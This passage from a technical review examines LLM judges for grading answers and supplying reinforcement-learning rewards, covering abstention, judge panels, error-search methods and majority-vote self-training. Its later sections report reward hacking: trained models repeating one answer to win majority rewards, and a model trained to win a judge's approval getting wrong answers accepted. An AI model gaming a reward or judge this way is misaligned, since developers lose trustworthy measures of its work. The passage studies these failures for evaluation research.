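A developer can also set the abstention threshold to limit the error rate. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) did this for judges of factual answers in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. They measured uncertainty by how evenly the judge's probability was spread over the possible verdicts, rather than by comparing solutions. They then used labelled answers to look for the highest uncertainty at which they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below a chosen limit. A limit of 5% requires at least 59 labelled answers, even if the judge makes no mistakes on them.

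When the judge was too uncertain, it received three web search results and graded again, abstaining if it was still too uncertain. In one test, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to questions from the Natural Questions dataset. With a limit of 20% wrong verdicts, it graded 7% of the answers without search and 82% with it.

With a stricter error limit of 5%, no judge graded more than 21% of the answers in any of the four datasets, even with search. The formal guarantee covers only thresholds fixed in advance, but the main results used thresholds chosen after trying many. Still, the observed error rate stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, model and dataset.

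### Judges from other model families

Adding judges from other model families can reduce shared errors. Researchers often express the benefit as an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, ten judges count as ten. If r is 0.2, ten judges count as 3.6, and no number of judges can count as more than five.

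The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families, but their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. The panel was barely more accurate than its best member on one dataset (72.0% versus 71.8%) and less accurate on another (77.7% versus 84.2%). On the first dataset, even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

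The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked labels for e-commerce products, did better. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but together they beat each individual judge. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

Mixing strong and weak judges lowers the correlation between judges much more than mixing companies does. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one, compared with 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

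Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority vote's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without the small judges. Independent votes don't help much if they are often wrong. Ma and Zhang likewise found no pair of solvers that clearly beat its stronger member.

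Some developers add another judge only when the others disagree. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each graded every case, and GPT-6 Astra settled the disagreements. This limits the extra grading, but the fourth judge never sees a case that all three get wrong in the same way.

### Using a mismatch to decide what to check

Instead of rejecting every answer that differs from its own, a judge could use the difference to find out what it needs to check. Jin and colleagues built MirageCheck on this idea for their questions about medical images. It retests answers that a model has already accepted in a plain check, using three steps called Contrast, Measure and Bind. Suppose the question is which lung contains a shadow, and the model has accepted the answer "left":

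1. **Find the distinction.** The model answers the question again without seeing the candidate. If it now answers "right", it turns the difference into a neutral question, such as which side of the image the shadow is on.
2. **Measure it blind.** In a new conversation, the model sees only the image and the neutral question, and records what it observes.
3. **Decide from the measurement.** The model then receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, without the image, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if that is the candidate's.

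The model's new answer never counts as a vote. Even if it is wrong, it can direct the check to the feature that matters.

The table shows averages over six models and five datasets. The shares of correct answers accepted follow from the other two columns.

| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain check | 84% | 73% | 55.5% |
| Solve again without the candidate, then compare | 95% | 90% | 52.6% |
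| Describe the image first, then judge the candidate | 74% | 59% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 62% | 40% | 61.2% |

MirageCheck reversed about 46% of the plain check's wrong acceptances and 26% of its right ones. This is better than rejecting answers at random, but a balanced accuracy of 61% is still low. On one dataset, MedXpert-QA, balanced accuracy was slightly lower than with the plain check (51.8% versus 52.0%), so MirageCheck only made the model stricter.

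MirageCheck retests only accepted answers, so it can't correct false rejections. It also adds new ones, raising the share of correct answers rejected from 16% to 38%. It is most useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. If a judge's errors are mostly rejections of correct answers, a developer could try applying the same steps to the answers it rejects. The procedure takes about four extra calls per retested answer.

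Jin and colleagues also let the models revise their answers over five rounds, using the verdicts as feedback. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the plain check. With MirageCheck, which gave better verdicts, it stayed level at 41.3%.

### Looking for specific errors

A judge can also skip the comparison and look for errors in the candidate's working. This suits proofs, which a judge can't simply match against its own. But judges also report errors that aren't there.

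In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) address the verdict's dependence on the judge's solution by separating the search for errors from the decision about each one. They designed their method, OSVerify, for problems where valid solutions are rare and experts must review everything the judge accepts.

A model first lists possible errors in the whole solution. It then splits the solution into two parts, splits each part again, and lists possible errors in every part with the full text still in view. This takes up to seven passes.

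A validator, which can be the same model, then checks each proposed error separately, 16 times. Each time, it decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The error's score is the fraction of runs in which the validator judges it serious, so 12 of 16 gives 0.75. The solution gets the score of its highest-scoring error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

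Nie and colleagues chose thresholds that rejected at most 5% of valid solutions, then measured the share of invalid ones that OSVerify caught. They compared it with 16 votes on the solution as a whole:

| Problems | Model | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | gpt-oss-120b | 69% | 85% | 83% |
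| Research mathematics | gpt-oss-120b | 36% | 58% | 62% |
| Putnam competition | GPT-5 mini | 58% | 83% | not tested |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5 mini | 83% | 86% | not tested |
| Research mathematics | GPT-5 mini | 43% | 60% | not tested |

If 5% of all solutions are valid, the first row implies that experts using voting would read about 13 solutions for each valid one they find, compared with 7 using OSVerify and 3 using the trained validator.

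Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for testing, so all these figures may be somewhat optimistic. They also didn't compare OSVerify with a judge that solves the problem first. On the research problems, gpt-oss-120b did better with OSVerify than with voting at every token budget they tried, so the improvement doesn't come only from extra computation.

Shared errors can still go undetected. If the model classifies a wrong step as correct, it may not list that step as a possible error, or the validator may dismiss it. But the method can find mistakes that other reviewers miss. With stronger models, OSVerify found errors in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the errors, though the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

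### Sending accepted claims to a judge with a source

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) deals with cases where every judge on a panel is wrong about a factual claim, so checking for disagreement can't reveal the mistake. Three small judges decide by majority vote whether a claim is true.

A developer first tests the panel on claims known to be false, to see whether all three judges accept the same ones more often than chance would explain. All three accepted 15.9% of the false claims with an altered number, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. This figure excludes claims that GPT-4o also failed to recognise as false.

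If the panel fails the test, every claim that the majority accepts goes back to the same judges with a trusted source, even if the vote was unanimous. These are the results for altered numbers, in batches of 300 claims:

| Which claims the judges see with a source | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Those on which they disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
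| Those the majority accepts (JuryProbe) | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 900 |

JuryProbe eliminated the unanimous mistakes at nearly the same cost as rechecking disagreements. Like MirageCheck, it never retests a rejection, so 42% of true claims remain rejected. Providing a source for every claim fixed both kinds of error but took twice as many extra calls. Zhou and Lin say the calls cost very little compared with finding the sources.

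The 0% is a best case because the sources directly contradicted the altered claims. On scientific claims, using a simple keyword search in place of a trusted source cut false acceptance from 21.1% to 2.1%, but also cut acceptance of true claims from 59.5% to 32.6%. All of the benefit comes from the source, and the initial test only determines whether the panel needs one. In mathematics or programming, a checked solution or a set of test cases could serve the same purpose as the source.

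### Telling the judge to credit alternative methods

Some grading prompts tell the judge to accept methods other than the reference's. The prompt in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, allows comparable marks for defensible alternative solutions and tells the judge not to penalise the same mistake twice when later steps follow from it. *RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, allows alternative steps if they don't contradict key facts in the reference solution.

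There is little evidence that such instructions work. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, names credit for defensible alternatives as one of the central gaps in how such grading has been validated. The physics experiments give some reason for doubt, because Yeadon and colleagues' prompt included such an instruction and wrong solutions still misled the markers. RefGrader's condition could cause the same problem, because a correct answer may contradict a wrong reference.

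An instruction to be generous could also lead the judge to accept more wrong answers. An experimenter could test this by having a judge grade the same answers with and without the instruction. These should include correct answers reached by unusual methods and wrong answers that merely look original.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that without a reference solution or marking scheme, a proof grader had difficulty assessing partial progress on problems it struggled to solve. Nagl recommends using a rubric that lists the acceptable alternatives for each task and still having an examiner read every script.

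### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers still need human labels to measure the errors that remain after any of these remedies. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how much a judge can reduce the number of labels needed to estimate a model's average score. The limit does not apply to verdicts on single answers.

Suppose a developer has human labels for n answers and a judge's verdicts for a very large number. The average verdict gives a biased score, but the developer can estimate the bias from the n labelled answers and subtract it. With the best weighting, the result is as precise as an estimate from

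n / (1 − r²)

human labels alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Dorner and colleagues showed that no unbiased method using only these labels and verdicts can do better.

They also proved that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. The judge can then cut the number of labels needed by at most half.

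A judge can agree with the labels often and still contribute little. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 85% of the correct answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. The judge is right 80% of the time, the same rate as a judge that accepts everything. The r² between its verdicts and the labels is about 0.18, so with its verdicts added, 1,000 labels would be as informative as about 1,220 labels alone.

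In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. This limit doesn't apply when judging is substantially easier than answering. A checked reference can make judging that much easier, because the judge then only has to compare the answer with the reference.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer wants to evaluate a new model on 2,200 engineering questions that have numerical answers but no answer key. The figures that follow are invented.

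An engineer solves 200 randomly chosen questions and grades the model's answers to them, finding 120 correct and 80 wrong. The judge solves the same 200 without seeing the model's answers. It gets 140 right, counting unfinished attempts as failures, so its competence is 70%. The developer then tries two ways of grading the 200 answers:

| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
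|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic judgment | 108 of 120 | 36 of 80 | 72.5% |
| Solve separately, then match | 102 of 120 | 12 of 80 | 85% |

Solving first is clearly better here. If the judge had solved only 30% of the questions, holistic judgment might have worked better, and searching for specific errors would also have been worth trying.

A developer who only needs this one model's average score can stop here. The 200 labels alone give 60%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Adding the judge's verdicts on the other 2,000 answers, with the correction for bias, reduces the standard error to about 2.6 points.

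Better references are worth paying for if the developer plans to grade many models on these questions. The judge now solves each question five times. In the sample, at least four of the five solutions agreed on 140 questions, and the shared answer was right on 126 of them. On the other 60, the most common answer was right on only 21.

An engineer should therefore check the references for the questions where the solutions disagree, about 600 of the remaining 2,000. Dropping those questions would take less work, but they are probably the hardest. Dorner and colleagues warn that abstaining can bias an evaluation if it is related to how well the model performs.

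That leaves 1,400 questions on which the judge's solutions mostly agree, and about 140 of these will have wrong references. A judge from another model family can solve them too. In the sample, the second judge's answers differed from 7 of the 14 wrong references and from 6 of the 126 right ones. At those rates, it would flag about 130 more questions for the engineer, about 70 of them with wrong references.

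The engineer would check about 730 references instead of 2,000. At ten minutes each, this would take about 120 hours instead of 330, plus the time to correct the wrong ones and decide how much rounding to allow. About 70 wrong references would remain, or 3.5% of the 2,000. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 14 cases in the sample. The developer may find some of the remaining errors later by rechecking references when several strong models give the same conflicting answer.

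## What a model learns when such a judge supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning from a judge's verdicts, a model samples several answers to each question and the judge grades them. Training then makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new answers.

### One update

Suppose a model answers the triangle question eight times. Three answers are 3, which is correct. Four are 0 because the model dropped the minus sign, and one is 6. The judge dropped the same minus sign when it solved the problem, so it also got 0, and it accepts only answers that match its own. The four answers of 0 each get a reward of 1, and the rest get nothing.

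The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO, the training method behind RM-R1, therefore gives each answer of 0 an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and every other answer an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The update discourages the three correct answers as strongly as the answer of 6.

The result depends on what the judge's own solution happens to be:

| Sampled answers | Judge's solution is 0 | Judge's solution is 3 | Judge's solution is 12 |
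|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers of 3 (correct) | −1 | +1.29 | 0 |
| Four answers of 0 | +1 | −0.77 | 0 |
| One answer of 6 | −1 | −0.77 | 0 |

A judge that gets 12 rejects all three correct answers, just like the judge that gets 0, but it also rejects the other five. All eight rewards are then equal, so the question doesn't change the model. Under strict matching, a judge's wrong solution affects the model only if at least one sampled answer shares the mistake, so the shared-error rate matters more here than the number of questions the judge gets wrong.

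Training reinforces the judge's mistake most strongly when few of the model's answers share it. If the judge's solution were 6, the single matching answer would get +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. Once all eight answers repeat the judge's error, the rewards are equal again, so training on this question does nothing to correct the model.

### Letting a judge choose an agent's instructions

Chen and colleagues, who derived the agreement formula, also tested judges in SkillOpt, a program that rewrites a model's instructions without changing its weights. The judge decided only whether to keep each rewrite. The researchers compared its decisions with decisions based on the known answers and with random acceptance.

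They had screened the judges beforehand. A judge passed if its within-question AUC was above 0.5 by more than the margin of error.

| Questions | What decided | Final score | Harmful changes accepted | Useful changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Known answers | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Factual | Judge that passed | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Factual | Judge that failed | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Factual | Random choice | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
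| Mathematics | Known answers | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Random choice | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The judge that passed accepted no harmful changes, but it rejected 44% of the useful ones. Its final score on factual questions was the lowest of the four, below random choice, though their ranges overlapped. On mathematics, the failing judge did worse than random choice, and their ranges did not overlap.

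These results are averages over three runs for factual questions and two for mathematics. Chen and colleagues call them preliminary and say that they support claims about the type of error but not its size. On mathematics, even using the known answers was barely better than random choice, so there was little room for any judge to improve on it.

False rejections also do less harm here than in reinforcement learning. Rejecting a useful rewrite leaves the old instructions in place, but if the judge rejects a correct answer and accepts a wrong one in the same GRPO group, the update makes the correct answer less likely.

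### Five rounds of feedback

The self-correction test by Jin and colleagues didn't change any weights either. The model answered a question, received its own verdict on the answer with an explanation, and tried again, for up to five rounds.

Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and accepted by the judge. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%. The share of initially wrong cases in which the judge had accepted a wrong answer at least once grew by 9 to 15 percentage points over the rounds, so repeating the process mostly gave the judge more chances to approve a mistake.

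The feedback prompt asked for a "corrected answer" even when the verdict was "correct", which may have led models to abandon some right answers. That can't fully explain the fall in average accuracy, because accuracy held steady when MirageCheck supplied the verdicts. In a separate run on two of the datasets, five of the six models lost accuracy, with Qwen3-VL-8B losing 17.2 points. Jin and colleagues describe that run as a limited stress test and don't claim that every feedback loop makes models worse.

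### Training on a model's own majority answer

The closest experiments that change the model's weights have no separate judge. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics question 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched it. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, applied the same idea to test questions without using their known answers.

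Early in training, the judge's rewards worked about as well as rewards for matching known answers. At their peak, they roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it hadn't trained on. But on DAPO, a hard set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with known answers kept improving the model. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had learned to end nearly every response with the same answer, whatever the question.

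*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers tuned the settings extensively and still saw a collapse after about 1,000 steps. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable through prolonged training on its own majority answers.

#### Why the majority answer takes over

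He and colleagues prove that, for a single question, this reward concentrates the model on its initial majority answer, right or wrong. The proof assumes that the majority answer doesn't change and that every update makes it more likely. If the majority answer has probability p, a complete round of optimisation changes it to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, the eight answers to the triangle question would change like this:

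| Complete rounds | Answer 0 (majority) | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| 2 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 89% | 8% | 3% |

In real training, each step moves the model only part of the way, but in the same direction. The arithmetic would be the same for a separate judge whose solution was always 0.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong label. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or the majority in a particular sample may differ from that answer by chance. Sampling more answers helps only with the second cause.

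*TTRL* offers a reason why training can work even when many labels are wrong. If the answers are scattered, most wrong answers differ from the wrong label and correctly earn nothing. But an update can still reinforce wrong answers when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, and only two agree with each other and match the label. Six of the eight rewards are then correct. After standardising, however, the two matching answers get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each, so the update makes only wrong answers more likely.

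#### Wrong answers that become permanent

An average score can rise while a model gets worse on many questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through this kind of training. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models got worse on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The models also became more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time, a large benefit that those two figures leave out.

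The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of problems, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the problems it ended up failing, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first and almost never by the last third of training. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the same 500 problems.

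A small training set prevents a general collapse, but the model can still settle on wrong answers to the problems in it. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. They then trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong and the model's answers had become more consistent, yet its scores on two other benchmarks had improved.

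#### Why wrong labels can do little harm elsewhere

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* how training on wrong answers can still improve a model. Each update combines many questions, and in batches of 64 to 128, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The other questions accounted for the rest. Unrelated errors in their labels largely cancel out, but errors that all favour the same kind of answer add up.

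To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B's answers and estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the update from correct rewards. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means they point in opposing directions. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the correct update |
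|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| Errors that reward short wrong answers and penalise long correct ones | 20% | 0.29 |
| Random errors | 31% | 1.04 |
| Errors that reward short wrong answers and penalise long correct ones | 31% | −0.13 |
| The model's own majority answer | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| A trained reward model | Not applicable | 0.98 |

This makes the pattern of a solve-then-judge grader's mistakes more important than their number. Isolated wrong facts would mostly cancel out. But a judge that often loses minus signs, or that rejects every rounded answer, repeats its mistake on many questions, and a model could learn that habit and apply it to new ones. Wilson and colleagues didn't test such a judge, but their reward model has a mild version of the problem, since its preferences recur across questions.

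The cancellation also has limits. On MATH-500, training with known answers raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with majority labels raised it to only 77.2%. These runs lasted only about 26 steps. Wilson and colleagues expect more harm when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, as happened in the experiments by Lin, Kuai and colleagues.

### How a separate judge differs

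A majority label is the model's most common answer, so it always matches some of the sampled answers, and when it is wrong it rewards the model's most common mistake. A separate judge's wrong solution may match none of the samples, in which case it has no effect on that question. A separate judge may also reach the right answer when the majority is wrong and correct the mistake. How often this happens depends on how many errors the two models share.

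Majority labels also change as the model changes. A model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question, because that answer becomes the label. The model can't influence the solution of a fixed judge that solves each question without seeing the model's answers.

Shafayat and colleagues came close to this arrangement by taking all the labels from the original model before training began. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, labels from the original model were right almost as often as current ones (33% of questions against 35%). But the update they produced went only 63% as far in the right direction as the correct update, compared with 98% for current labels. The two findings are compatible, because a weaker update can slow learning without causing a collapse.

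A separate judge also has to be good at the task. He et al. tested a favourable case, in which a model judged its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. Checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the combination, an advantage that a judge lacks if it has to solve a problem to grade it. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, without the usual collapse. The base version improved with only one of the two judging prompts they tried.

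### Learned mistakes and exploits

A model trained with a faulty judge can learn the judge's mistakes, such as answering 0 to the triangle question because the judge does. It can also find outputs that earn the reward without solving the problem, such as the same answer to every question or a style that the judge scores highly.

Researchers have clearly shown that models can exploit the reward. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the model exploited the majority rule by repeating a single answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that worked through a problem correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer because that answer won the majority vote. Zhou's earlier test suggests that models can also exploit a separate judge, since the judge accepted most of the wrong answers from a model trained to win its approval.

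That judge rejected nearly all of them when it had to write its own answer first. So solving first can block an exploit, at least on school mathematics that is easy for the judge. It doesn't stop the model from learning the judge's mistakes, because an answer that repeats the judge's error passes the comparison.

The evidence for learned mistakes is less direct. Lin, Kuai and colleagues and He and colleagues trained models that became fixed on wrong labels, but those labels were the models' own majority answers. None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts of a separate solve-then-judge grader and counted how often it adopted that judge's wrong answers. A suitable test would use questions that the model usually gets right and the judge consistently gets wrong, then check whether the model switches to the judge's answers and makes the same kind of mistake on new questions.

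Learned mistakes would also be harder to notice. A model that gives every question the same answer is easy to spot by reading a few responses, but a dropped minus sign looks like any other slip. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the model's peak accuracy by checking it on 1% of the DAPO problems, for which they had known answers. If the judge had supplied those answers, the check would have counted the judge's mistakes as correct.
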